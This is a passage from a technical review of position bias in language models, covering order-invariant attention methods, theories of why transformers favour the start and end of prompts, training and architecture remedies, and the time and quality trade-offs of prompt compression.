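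The second change is to the positions, which PINE assigns according to content. When the model updates the tokens of one document, it treats that document as the last in the list. It orders the others by importance, with the most important closest. To find the importance of document B for document A, PINE computes ordinary attention weights without any position signal and averages them over B's length:

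importance(A, B) = Σ softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / (number of tokens in B)

The sum runs over every token i in A and every token j in B. If document 2 is more important to document 1 than document 3 is, the order becomes 3, 2, 1 when the model updates document 1, whatever order the user supplied. Each token after the documents, including each token of the answer, gets its own ranking. The reordering changes only the position numbers used by RoPE, which can differ from one query to the next, and the text itself stays in place.

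The proof of order invariance proceeds layer by layer. The vectors entering the first layer depend only on the words. If the vectors entering a layer do not depend on document order, neither do the importance scores, since PINE computes them without positions. The ranking and the new position numbers follow from these scores, so they do not depend on the order either. Because the mask also treats all documents alike, the output of attention is the same for any order. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so the same argument applies to the next layer, and so on to the answer. The proof requires both the mask and the new position numbers in every layer and head.

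The proof assumes that no two documents have the same importance score. When scores tie, the original order can still affect the result. Ties are common in practice because the scores lie close together and models usually store numbers in a 16-bit format that is too imprecise to separate them. Yoon and colleagues found that prompts with 30 documents had only 17.3 distinct scores on average, which made 42% of the documents indistinguishable by score.

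Wang and colleagues give the added complexity as order nk log k for n tokens and k documents, because the documents must be sorted for each token. With 3,000 tokens and 20 documents, this is about 260,000 comparisons per head and layer, far fewer than the 4.5 million query-key matches. But the formula leaves out the importance scores, which require another round of matching that grows with the square of the prompt length.

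The measured times were much longer than the formula suggests. PINE took about twice as long as normal processing when judging pairs of answers and about eight times as long on questions with 20 documents. Wang and colleagues say they had not optimised the code, which still contained a loop, and expect that others could speed it up. Memory use hardly changed, and a 70-billion-parameter model still fitted on three A100 chips with 80 GB each.

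### Whether invariance raises accuracy or only consistency

On the standard test with Llama-3-70B, PINE scored 1.2 points above the unmodified model's average with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. It avoided the unmodified model's low scores at the worst positions but also lost the high scores at the best ones, so the benefit was consistency. Wang and colleagues suspect that the importance scores become less reliable as the number of documents grows.

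The results for judging look much better. RewardBench is a collection of 23 datasets in which a model has to pick the better of two answers. On its reasoning part, which covers mathematics and code, Wang and colleagues report gains of eight to ten points for several models over a random order of the two answers. The table adds the mean of the two fixed orders for comparison:

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Mean of the two | Random order | PINE |
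|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

A random order should score close to the mean of the two fixed orders. For three of these models it scored below both, which the paper does not explain. Compared with the mean, PINE's gain for Llama-3-8B shrinks from eight points to almost nothing, and Qwen-1.5-72B loses seven points. The other three models still gain between three and seven points, so PINE seems to improve some models' judgement as well as make it steadier. Over all of RewardBench, the differences from the mean are mostly small. PINE also made some models try to solve the user's problem instead of comparing the two answers,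 or give their verdict in the wrong format.

For judging pairs, the obvious alternative to PINE is to run the model on both orders and average the results. This takes two passes, which is about as long as PINE takes. On the full benchmark, Llama-3-8B scored 65.9% with averaging and 66.7% with PINE, while Qwen-1.5-7B scored 61.3% with averaging and 61.5% with PINE. On the reasoning part, PINE was ahead by four to five points.

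Yoon and colleagues tested PINE independently and proposed a simpler method, RoToR, which sorts the documents once by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. When the model updates a document, RoToR rotates the list until that document comes last. With the order A, B, C, D, the list for B becomes C, D, A, B. The question always gets the same fixed order. This avoids the importance scores and their ties, and it cut PINE's running time by 43% with 30 documents. With 20 documents, the two methods compared with the unmodified models as follows:

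| Model and method | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 54.8% | 52.6% | 52.8% | 52.4% | 51.0% | 52.7% | 3.8 |
| PINE | 56.2% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 55.7% | 0.7 |
| RoToR | 61.4% | 59.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.8% | 60.0% | 1.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, unmodified | 72.5% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 58.2% | 60.3% | 16.5 |
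| PINE | 59.1% | 59.4% | 59.1% | 58.6% | 59.2% | 59.1% | 0.8 |
| RoToR | 62.6% | 62.9% | 62.7% | 63.0% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 0.4 |

These results show fairly clearly that accuracy and consistency are separate. Llama had little position bias to remove, yet both methods beat its accuracy even with the gold document in its best position. Their advantage must come from something other than invariance, perhaps from letting the documents attend to each other in both directions. An experiment by Wang and colleagues also suggests this. They kept the two-way mask but left the positions unchanged, which gives up the guarantee of invariance, and accuracy fell by only 0.3 points with 10 documents and 1.5 with 20. Qwen had a large bias, and PINE removed nearly all of it but lowered average accuracy by about a point. A user who could put the gold document first would lose 13 points by switching PINE on.

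Invariance to order can also lower accuracy when the order carries meaning. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 65.5% over different orders of the answer options, compared with 63.6% for PINE and 62.8% for RoToR. Some options, such as "None of the above", only make sense at the end of the list. Yoon and colleagues therefore ran both the original model and RoToR on each question and kept the more confident answer, with a bonus for the original model. Running both raised the average to 65.7%, 0.2 points above the original model alone.

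### Letting the model reason before it answers

Another way to spend computation on a query is to let a current model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested this on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in October 2026. With 20 documents, accuracy varied less with the gold document's position when the models' thinking mode was on. They call this a costly but general solution. Unlike calibration or PINE, it doesn't require access to the model's attention.

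Among 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% and had missed the most relevant document in 28%. Reasoning may therefore help the model compare documents more carefully, whatever their positions. But on multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V4 scored lower with thinking than without, perhaps because it overthought simple questions.

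However, most of the models showed little position bias in English even without thinking. The spread across positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and between 2.1 and 3.5 for the seven larger models, including GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per position, spreads of two or three points may be mostly noise. The test was also easier than the original, because the distractors were random passages instead of close matches to the question. Larger spreads remained in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

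## The case for changing training or architecture

Letting a model reason at length reduces position bias, but it requires extra computation for every question. Supporters of a fourth approach argue that the bias comes from the way developers build and train language models, so developers should correct it once, at that stage. The finished model would then need no calibration passes, special masks or edited prompts.

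Several theories from 2025 and 2026 support the first half of this argument. According to these theories, the bias comes from the transformer's basic design, and in one of them it is present even in untrained models.

### Why stacked attention favours the beginning

In the first attention layer, a token collects information directly from earlier tokens. In the second, it collects from tokens that have already done some collecting, so early text also reaches it indirectly. Wu and colleagues worked out what this does over many layers. They write the attention weights of layer t as a matrix A⁽ᵗ⁾ with one row per token. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives P_ij, the share of token i's final content that traces back to input token j. Their main theorem states that as the number of layers t grows,

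P_i1 → 1, and P_ij ≤ C · (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ for every later token j

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. In a deep enough network, everything traces back to the first token, whatever the text says.

The first token's influence grows with each layer. It can attend only to itself, so other tokens never dilute its content. Every other token takes in some of that content in every layer, because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. If three tokens each spread their attention equally over the tokens they can attend to, each input accounts for a third of the last token's content after one layer. After two layers the shares are 61%, 28% and 11%, and after three the first token's share is 79%.

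Position encoding pulls the other way. Wu and colleagues analysed ALiBi, an alternative to RoPE that lowers a match score by a fixed amount m for every token of distance. After t layers, the influence of a token x places back is proportional to

(t + x choose x) · e^(−mx)

The first factor is the number of routes through the layers, which grows with distance, and the second is the penalty. Influence peaks at a distance of t / (e^m − 1). With m = 0.1, the peak is about 304 tokens back for 32 layers and 608 for 64, so influence shifts further toward the start in deeper models. For RoPE, Wu and colleagues obtained a similar formula with a gentler penalty, assuming that the model uses only its slowest-rotating pair of dimensions.

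Both formulas have a single peak, so neither produces the two high ends of a U. The theorem on depth is also too strong, since an 80-layer model does use tokens after the first. It assumes a network made only of attention layers with bounded weights, which omits part of a real transformer.

### What residual connections change

The three-token example has so far left out the residual connection, which adds a layer's output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Each token therefore keeps some of its own information from one layer to the next. If the old vector and the attention output count equally, the tokens' shares of influence after two layers become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token now has the least.

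Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, build this into the mathematics by replacing each attention matrix with

R⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1 − λ_t) · I + λ_t · A⁽ᵗ⁾

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged, and λ_t is the weight of attention in layer t. Setting λ_t to 1 gives the earlier theory. They prove that each further layer of causal attention moves influence toward the start, while a smaller λ_t keeps more of it near the end. Position encodings that favor recent tokens, such as ALiBi, also move influence toward the end. The proofs assume that the earlier of any two tokens puts at least as much of its attention on any opening stretch of the text as the later one does. In the RoPE models they examined, this assumption failed in about 0.4% of comparisons, and only by tiny amounts.

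Their result for infinite depth corrects the theorem of Wu and colleagues. All influence collapses onto the first token if and only if the sum λ₁ + λ₂ + … grows without limit. Residual connections alone therefore don't prevent the collapse, because the sum grows without limit for any fixed λ above zero. Real models have a finite number of layers, so they never collapse completely.

Herasimchyk and colleagues then tested the theory on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured λ_t in each layer by comparing the size of the attention output with that of the vector it is added to. To measure influence, they calculated how strongly a small change to each input token would alter the probability of the predicted next token. The gap between theory and measurement is the average distance influence would have to move for the two to match, as a fraction of the prompt's length.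 It was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half and 0.09 with the measured values. When they strengthened or weakened attention inside six of the models, the theory predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons. This is strong evidence for the theory's account of influence, at least in the short, 256-token texts they mainly used. They leave the link between influence and correct answers to future work.

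### A bias that exists before training

Trained models supplied the values of λ in that test, so it cannot separate the effect of the design from that of training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, does so by studying models with random weights. Before training, queries and keys have nothing to do with each other, so a token spreads its attention almost equally over everything it can see, exactly as in the three-token example. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, H the number of layers and α the weight of attention in each. With no residual connections, the influence of position x on the last token is

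ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

which is highest at the start and falls to almost nothing in the middle of a deep network. With residual connections it becomes

ρ(x) = (1 − α)^H · δ(1 − x) + Σ_{r=1}^{H} (H choose r) · α^r · (1 − α)^(H−r) · (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r − 1)!

The first term is a spike at the last token, whose content can stay in place through all the layers. In the sum, r is the number of layers in which attention moves information.

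Chowdhury checked the formula on an untrained Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens. The predicted and measured rankings of positions had a correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made no difference, because rotating a random vector gives an equally random vector. RoPE therefore cannot be the only cause of position bias, although some of the work on rescaling assumes it is.

However, the formula explains less of the lost-in-the-middle pattern than the paper suggests. Every term in the sum is flat or falls from the start of the prompt to the end, except the spike at the last token. With two layers and α = ½, the density of influence is 1.08 a tenth of the way through the prompt, 0.67 in the middle and 0.53 nine-tenths of the way through. The last token has a quarter of all influence, but in the standard test it belongs to the question, so the last document would have less influence than the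 middle one. The last document's advantage in real models must therefore have another cause.

In other theories, position encoding contributes to the bias. Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon*, model tokens as points on a circle that drift toward the earlier tokens they attend to, with nearer tokens pulling harder. They prove that retrieval in this toy model follows a U-shaped curve with a single lowest point. The causal mask favors the start of the prompt, and the stronger pull of nearer tokens favors the end. The proof covers only shallow networks, and the permitted depth shrinks to zero as the preference for near tokens disappears. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, likewise conclude that neither causal masking nor residual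 connections force a U-shaped curve on their own.

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much the vectors at each position contribute to the next word at each layer of four trained models. The share of the most recent words grew with depth while the share of the first words shrank, which seems to contradict the idea that depth favours the start. But a model predicts from its last token, so by the final layer the useful information must already have moved there, wherever in the text it came from. The measurements show where information sits at each layer but do not settle which input supplied it. More relevant here, the profiles hardly changed when the words were scrambled, so they seem to be a property of the model rather than the text.

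### Whether training can overcome it

Chowdhury argues that ordinary training will not remove a position bias that exists before training. The signal that teaches a model to use a position weakens by the same factor as the position's influence, so the model learns to use the middle most slowly. In Qwen2-0.5B, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training, and about 1,000 times after full training. Chowdhury measured influence, not accuracy, and explicitly does not claim that the bias is insurmountable.

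There is good evidence that the architecture does not make position bias inevitable. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models from scratch on memory tasks. GPT-2 models trained to recall a whole list did so almost perfectly at every position. When the training also included a task that needed only the latest items, GPT-2 produced a U-shaped recall curve. Llama-3.2-1B stayed nearly flawless in both cases. All the models had a causal mask and residual connections, so the training demands determined whether the U appeared.

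Li and colleagues found that most of the current models they tested still had a U-shaped curve with 20 documents, though it was usually shallow in English. A model's architecture seems to give it an initial position bias that training can strengthen or nearly cancel.

CALIOPE's Moses setting removed most of the bias in Llama-3.1-8B by changing only position numbers. This result weakens one of Chowdhury's conclusions, that changes to RoPE merely treat a symptom, because a remedy can work without acting on the original cause. The case for better training still holds, since ordinary text does little to train a model to treat all positions alike.

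### Training with answers at random positions

An, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, attribute position bias to the training data. A model learning to predict the next word mostly needs the few words just before it. Later, when it is trained to follow instructions, the most important instructions usually come at the start of the prompt. This training may teach the model that nothing important appears in the middle.

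Their remedy, information-intensive training, uses data in which the answer can be anywhere:

1. Take a passage of about 128 tokens from a news article and have GPT-4-Turbo write a question and answer about its details.
2. Hide the passage at a random place among unrelated passages of the same size, to make a prompt of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.
3. For some questions, use two or more passages from one article and scatter them, so that the model has to combine them.
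4. Train the model to produce the answer from the whole prompt.

The training data contained 1.1 million questions that were each about one passage, 300,000 that were each about several, 150,000 with short texts, and 200,000 general instructions. The last two groups were meant to preserve the model's other skills. An and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for one pass through the data to produce FILM-7B. Training took about 300 GPU-days on 128 A100 chips, or a little over two days of running time.

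They tested it on prompts of about 32,000 tokens. The model had to find a sentence from a fragment of it, name the Python function that contained a given line, or look up a database entry by its identifier. The table gives the position spread in each test, in points:

| Model | Sentences | Code | Database | Mean spread | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 32.1 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 56.2 | 47.3% |
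| LongAlign-7B-64K | 16.9 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 31.7 | 46.5 | 18.0 | 32.1 | 79.0% |
| FILM-7B | 6.1 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 13.9 | 85.9% |

A 7-billion-parameter model thus became more accurate and less sensitive to position than GPT-4-Turbo, which had generated its training questions. The skill carried over to code and database searches, which were not in the training data. On nine tasks closer to real use, the average score rose from 30.6 to 39.9. Nearly all of the gain came from question-answering tasks such as HotpotQA (42.4 to 62.1), while the three summarisation scores rose by half a point or less. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at 59%.

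These comparisons do not isolate the effect of random placement. LongAlign was also trained on long texts and still had a large spread, which suggests that training on long texts is not enough by itself. But LongAlign differs from FILM-7B in other ways. A fairer test would train a model on the same questions with the passage always at the start.

A smaller experiment by An and colleagues shows that part of the training was avoidable. With a fifth of the data, the mean spread was 23.6 points. Raising the RoPE base tenfold, which slows the rotation much as rescaling does, reduced the spread to 14.3 points in this shorter training, with a mean score of 84.9%. This almost matched the result of the full training and took roughly 60 GPU-days.

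He, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Never Lost in the Middle*, had earlier combined varied document positions with a fixed answer format. Their model first repeats the question, then lists the numbers of the documents that support an answer, and then answers. The question and document numbers therefore appear just before the answer, so the model no longer has to retrieve them from across the whole prompt. This adds a few dozen tokens to each answer.

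Junqing He and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter relative of Llama 2 in two stages. The first used 300,000 examples to extend the model's window to 8,000 tokens. The second, run on 16 A100 chips, used 90,000 examples, most of them built from Chinese questions. For 70% of the questions, the distractors came from a search engine, which made them hard, and for the rest they were random. The researchers shuffled the documents in half of the examples. In another 5%, no document held the answer, and the model had to say that it did not know.

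In the test, the model had to identify which of 20 or so Chinese passages a summary described. The trained model was about 99% accurate whether the right passage was in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th place. Accuracy for most other open models dropped sharply by 10th place and did not recover at the end. On ordinary questions, where the best documents normally come first, shuffling the top ten lowered the trained model's score by 3.7 points and ChatGLM2-6B-32K's by 17.3.

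### Learning from the model's own best position

Both methods need a large set of new examples. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, use the bias as a source of training data. If a model answers well when the gold document comes first, those answers can be used to train it for the other positions.

Their method, Pos2Distill, puts the gold document first and records the model's answer, along with the probability it gave to every possible token at each step. It then moves the gold document to four to six other positions and trains the model to reproduce those probabilities. Positions where the two sets of probabilities differ most count for more. A further term in the training goal holds the first position where it was. With 20 documents from NaturalQuestions, the results were:

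| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, before | 72.5% | 62.3% | 60.7% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 11.8 |
| after | 70.5% | 70.7% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% | 71.5% | 2.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, before | 73.6% | 57.3% | 56.9% | 57.3% | 60.9% | 61.2% | 16.7 |
| after | 69.9% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 68.4% | 2.6 |

In both models, accuracy rose by about eleven points for the middle position and fell by two to four for the first. No method in the earlier sections had both so small a spread and so large a rise in average accuracy on this test. Mistral reached 70.2% with only 250 training questions. The effect also held on prompts longer than those in training, and with 50 documents Mistral's spread fell from 17.8 points to 3.0.

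Simpler versions of the method did worse. Training Qwen1.5-7B on the text of the good answers, without the probabilities, lowered its average accuracy to 60.2%. Matching the probabilities without the last two refinements raised the average to 65.1%, but accuracy at the first position fell by twelve points and the last position became the best. Training can therefore shift the bias, just as a scaling factor can.

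In a version of their method for questions that need two documents, Wang, Xiong and colleagues place both documents side by side at the end of the prompt, record the model's written reasoning, and train the model to reason the same way when the documents are elsewhere. On Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between the best and worst placement fell from 11.6 points to 4.8. Accuracy with the two documents apart rose from about 29% to 47%.

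Larger models had less to gain. With 30 documents, Qwen2.5-32B's spread fell from 7.0 points to 3.8, and its average rose by about three points. The method can teach a model only what it already does in its best position, so it helps little when accuracy is low at every position.

### Changing position encoding and softmax

Retraining corrects a finished model, but a developer starting a new one can also change the design. Zehle and Aßenmacher list three such changes among the proposed remedies for the "lost in the middle" problem.

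The most drastic change is to leave out RoPE in some or all layers. Models without it can still infer word order from the causal mask, and they sometimes cope better with prompts longer than any in training. But the theories suggest that removing RoPE solves at most half the problem of position bias, because it leaves the mask's bias toward the start with nothing to offset it.

When Wu and colleagues trained small networks without position encoding on data favouring both ends, the networks learned to favour only the beginning. The theory also seems to hold for models that mix layers with and without RoPE. SmolLM3 leaves RoPE out of some of its layers, and Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted its influence profile about as well as those of ordinary RoPE models, with a gap of 0.11.

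A milder change is p-RoPE, which Barbero and colleagues proposed after studying how Gemma uses its rotations. It stops rotating the slowest pairs, those that would not complete a circle within the context window. With the standard speeds and a window of 8,000 tokens, these are roughly 22% of all pairs. They then match on meaning alone, at any distance. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, the slow pairs are also the ones that make attention fade over long distances. Removing their rotation should therefore help a model that underuses the start of the prompt, and might harm one that already favours it.

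Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025, addresses a different weakness. With ordinary softmax, each new distractor takes a little attention from the relevant token. Suppose the relevant token's score is 5 higher than every other token's. It receives 60% of the attention among 100 tokens, but only 1.5% among 10,000. Scalable-Softmax multiplies all scores by s · ln n before applying softmax, where n is the number of tokens and s is a number that the model learns. If s has the value at which the two methods agree at 100 tokens, the relevant token receives 69% at 10,000.

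Scalable-Softmax keeps attention sharp in a long prompt by multiplying attention scores by a factor that grows with the prompt's length. This enlarges every difference between scores, including any that comes from position. If distance lowers a token's score, that disadvantage will grow with the prompt unless the model learns to compensate.

### Replacing some or all of the attention

If causal attention gives the start of the prompt its advantage, that advantage should shrink when each token attends to less of the prompt. A sliding window limits each token to attending to the last few thousand tokens. Wu and colleagues proved that a narrower window slows the drift toward the first token. But when An and colleagues repeated their training with a 4,000-token window, accuracy dropped steeply once the answer was more than 4,000 tokens from the question. Information could in principle have travelled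 further by passing from layer to layer, but the model did not learn to do this.

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention altogether. They keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it with every token, so computation grows in proportion to the text's length. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compared two state-space models with a transformer of similar size, all trained on the same collection of text. It ran the ten-document test with 800 questions, placing the gold document in each of the ten positions.

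| Model | First position minus middle | Last position minus middle | Gold document only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (transformer) | +5.2 | +7.5 | 64.0% |
| Mamba-2.8B | −0.1 | +7.7 | 61.5% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | −1.8 | +10.5 | 61.9% |

The differences are in percentage points. As the theories predict, only the transformer favoured the start. All three models favoured the end, so replacing attention turned a U-shaped bias into a one-sided one. Mamba favoured the end despite having neither attention nor RoPE, so a preference for recent text can have more than one cause.

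Many recent designs are hybrids, with a few attention layers among the state-space ones. Behera and colleagues compared two otherwise similar 8-billion-parameter models from Nvidia, one pure Mamba-2 and one hybrid. The pure model did 0.8 points better at the start than in the middle, and the hybrid did 2.7 points better. This fits the theory, but the 1.9-point difference may be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 4.4). A newer hybrid, Nemotron-H 8B, clearly did better at the start, as did Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with advantages of 4.1 to 7.6 points.

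Changes to the prompt had effects just as large. On 200 questions, asking the question both before and after the documents gave a Mamba model an advantage of 10.3 points at the start, where it had previously shown none. Asking it only before the documents cut the model's advantage at the end from 7 points to 1, perhaps because Mamba keeps a running summary of its input and seeing the question first helps it select what to keep. A different prompt template cut the transformer's advantage at the start from 7.0 points to 0.5. Behera and colleagues call their results exploratory, and a difference between two designs is a weak reason to choose one over the other if a new template can nearly remove it.

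## How much computation each remedy saves or adds

Retraining a model takes a great deal of computation once but adds none to later queries, while calibration and PINE add computation to every query. Supporters of prompt compression say it improves answers and reduces computation.

Whether a remedy is worth the computation it adds depends partly on how often people use it. A training run or a search for scaling factors happens only once, so the computation it adds per query falls as people run more queries, while any computation the remedy repeats for each query does not. Some remedies also change the early part of the prompt and so lose the savings from caching. Papers on position bias often report the computation repeated for each query but rarely mention the effect on caching.

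### The break-even condition for compression

Compression saves time only if

C + P_short < P_long

where C is the compressor's own running time, P_short is the prefill time of the compressed prompt and P_long that of the original. Decoding takes about the same time in both cases, so it drops out. If prefill time is proportional to length, P_short is P_long divided by the compression ratio r, and the condition becomes

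P_long > C / (1 − 1/r)

A compressor that runs for one second saves time at 4x compression only if the full prompt would have needed more than 1.33 seconds of prefill. At 1.5x the full prompt must need more than three seconds, so mild compression is hard to justify on speed. No compression ratio helps if the compressor takes longer than the full prompt's prefill. Compression is a little more likely to save time on very long prompts, because attention computation grows quadratically with length and each removed token therefore saves more. Better serving software makes a saving less likely, since it shortens the prefill but not the compressor's work.

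In 2023, Jiang and colleagues ran LongLLMLingua on an Nvidia V100 and sent the compressed prompts to GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's API. Compression saved more time than it took. A 20-document prompt took 4.1 seconds in full and 2.1 seconds at 4x compression, including the time to compress it. On LongBench, with prompts of about 10,300 tokens, 6x compression cut the time from 15.6 to 6.1 seconds.

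The other timings show roughly how much of this time the compressor used. Choosing documents with BM25 takes almost no computation, and prompts cut to a similar length that way took 1.5 seconds for the short prompts and 4.6 for the long ones. LongLLMLingua's compression therefore took about 0.6 and 1.5 seconds, respectively. Dropping whole documents by LongLLMLingua's score, without deleting single tokens, took 1.7 seconds on the 20-document test. So choosing documents, which produced most of the accuracy gain, was also the faster part of the method. Selective-Context took 47 seconds on LongBench, three times as long as sending the full prompt.

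### Thirty thousand runs on different servers

Prefill has become much faster since then. In April 2026, Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues published *Prompt Compression in the Wild*, which reports more than 30,000 timed runs on open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and two commercial APIs. They tested LLMLingua, which uses the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to score tokens, and LLMLingua-2, a 355-million-parameter classifier that labels each token as worth keeping or not. Each compressor also had a smaller version. They ran the compressors on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip, an older GTX 1080 Ti gaming card and an Apple M1 Pro laptop chip.

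On the A100, LLMLingua took 21 seconds to compress 48,000 tokens by 1.5x. By the break-even formula, this saves time only if the full prefill takes more than a minute. Steps around the scoring model, which run one after another, took 13 of the 21 seconds. LLMLingua-2 took less than 3 seconds at any ratio, so at 4x it would save time once the full prefill takes about 4 seconds. Its model ran for only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds, and most of the rest was spent in code that processes the text chunk by chunk. Better software could probably remove much of this overhead. On a 4,000-token prompt, LLMLingua-2 took about three times as long on the gaming card as on the A100, and five times as long on the laptop.

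Kummer and colleagues then compressed prompts with LLMLingua-2 and measured the time until the main model produced its first token. A speed-up below 1x means compression made the user wait longer.

| Main model | Serving software | Prompt and compression ratio | Speed-up to the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Hugging Face Transformers | Over 2,000 tokens, 5x or more | 3x to 4x |
| Mistral 7B | Hugging Face Transformers | Shorter prompts or lower ratios | About 2.8x |
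| Mistral 7B | vLLM | Up to 4,000 tokens, up to 5x | Below 1x |
| Llama 3.1 70B | vLLM | Up to 1,000 tokens | 0.9x to 1.0x |
| Llama 3.1 70B | vLLM | 16,000 tokens | Up to 1.4x |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hugging Face TGI | Best case | Up to 2x |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini | OpenAI's API | All lengths | None reliable; below 0.5x for some long prompts |

Whether compression produced a large speed-up or a slowdown depended on the serving software. Hugging Face Transformers is a general research library, while vLLM is built to serve many users efficiently and processes prompts so quickly that compression can take longer than the time it saves. Kummer and colleagues suspect that commercial providers have optimised prefill at least as well, though they could not inspect the APIs and attribute much of the variation in API results to the network. They conclude that speed-ups above 1.3x require unoptimised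 software, a high-end chip, or a prompt of more than 10,000 tokens compressed by more than 4x. They also released a program that predicts the break-even prompt length for a given model and chip.

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 18% "end-to-end", much smaller than the gains in the table, and the paper never identifies the set-up behind that figure. The numbers are compatible because the table covers only the time to the first token, where compression helps most. A full answer adds decoding time, which compression hardly changes. If the wait for the first token is a share f of the original total time and compression makes that wait S times shorter, the total falls by a fraction f(1 − 1/S). An 18% saving therefore requires the first token to account for 63% of the original total if the speed-up is 1.4x, but only 27% if it is 3x. Kummer and colleagues also write that the speed-up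 stays constant for longer answers, but this can be true only of the seconds saved, because the same saving is a smaller proportion of a longer total time.

These tests handled one request at a time, so they measure waiting time more directly than the load on a busy server. A shorter prompt still leaves more capacity for other users, even when it doesn't speed up any answers. It also needs less memory. Kummer and colleagues report memory savings of up to 75% for prompts above 5,000 tokens, enough to move some work from data-centre chips to consumer cards with 0.3 seconds of added delay. The compressor offsets part of the saving because it needs memory too, 12.5 to 16.5 GB for LLMLingua and 2 to 3.25 GB for LLMLingua-2.

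LLMLingua's savings are also hard to predict. On prompts above 8,000 tokens, it missed its target for the share of text to keep by more than 15 percentage points on average, so a user who asks to keep half the tokens might get 35% or 65%. LLMLingua-2 stayed close to its target at every length.

Kummer and colleagues also ran LongLLMLingua, the version of LLMLingua designed to counter position bias, but left out its figures because they largely followed LLMLingua's. However, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that LongLLMLingua needs about twice LLMLingua's computation. *Less is More* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that agrees with this estimate. On an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and other devices, LLMLingua took 341 seconds to compress 37,500 tokens, and LongLLMLingua took 668.

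### What the saved computation does to the answers

Speed is worth little if the answers get worse. Kummer and colleagues used LLMLingua-2 to cut the LongBench tasks from an average of 10,300 tokens to 3,000, a ratio of about 3.7x. Their abstract describes quality as statistically unchanged for summaries, code and question answering, but the results by task are more mixed:

| Task | Effect of compression |
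|---|---|
| Summaries | Stable at ratios up to 5.7x |
| Questions about one document | Mistral 7B held steady or improved slightly; models with longer context windows got worse |
| Questions about several documents | Smaller losses, with slight gains for Mistral 7B |
| Code completion | Little change in one test, but clear losses in another at only 1.4x |
| Classification from worked examples | Losses of up to 52% |
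| Counting passages | From below 20% to below 4.5% |
| Finding a numbered passage | Large losses, to below 50% for some models that had done well |

The stable code result is weak evidence that compression preserves useful text, because LLMLingua-2 compressed only the supporting snippets, and the models did as well without any snippets. Compressing the worked examples in two other tasks also did little harm, but the models did not need those either. Deleting the snippets and examples would have saved more computation. The models failed to find numbered passages because the compressor had deleted the numbers.

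Mistral 7B probably gained from compression because its context window holds only 8,000 tokens. Questions from NarrativeQA, a dataset about books and film scripts, come with about 30,000 tokens of text. The evaluation had to cut off most of an uncompressed story, but compression shortened the text enough that some of every part could fit. Models with longer windows could already process the whole text, so compression only removed information.

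Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with three 7-billion-parameter models and a limit of 2,000 tokens. Their own compressor, CORE, keeps sentences that resemble the question or contain the kind of name, date or place it asks for. The table gives average F1 scores on six sets of questions:

| Model and context window | Full prompt | LongLLMLingua | LLMLingua-2 | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | 24.0 | 22.7 | 21.2 | 27.6 |
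| LongChat-7B, 32,000 tokens | 25.0 | 19.8 | 20.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 128,000 tokens | 43.4 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 35.3 |

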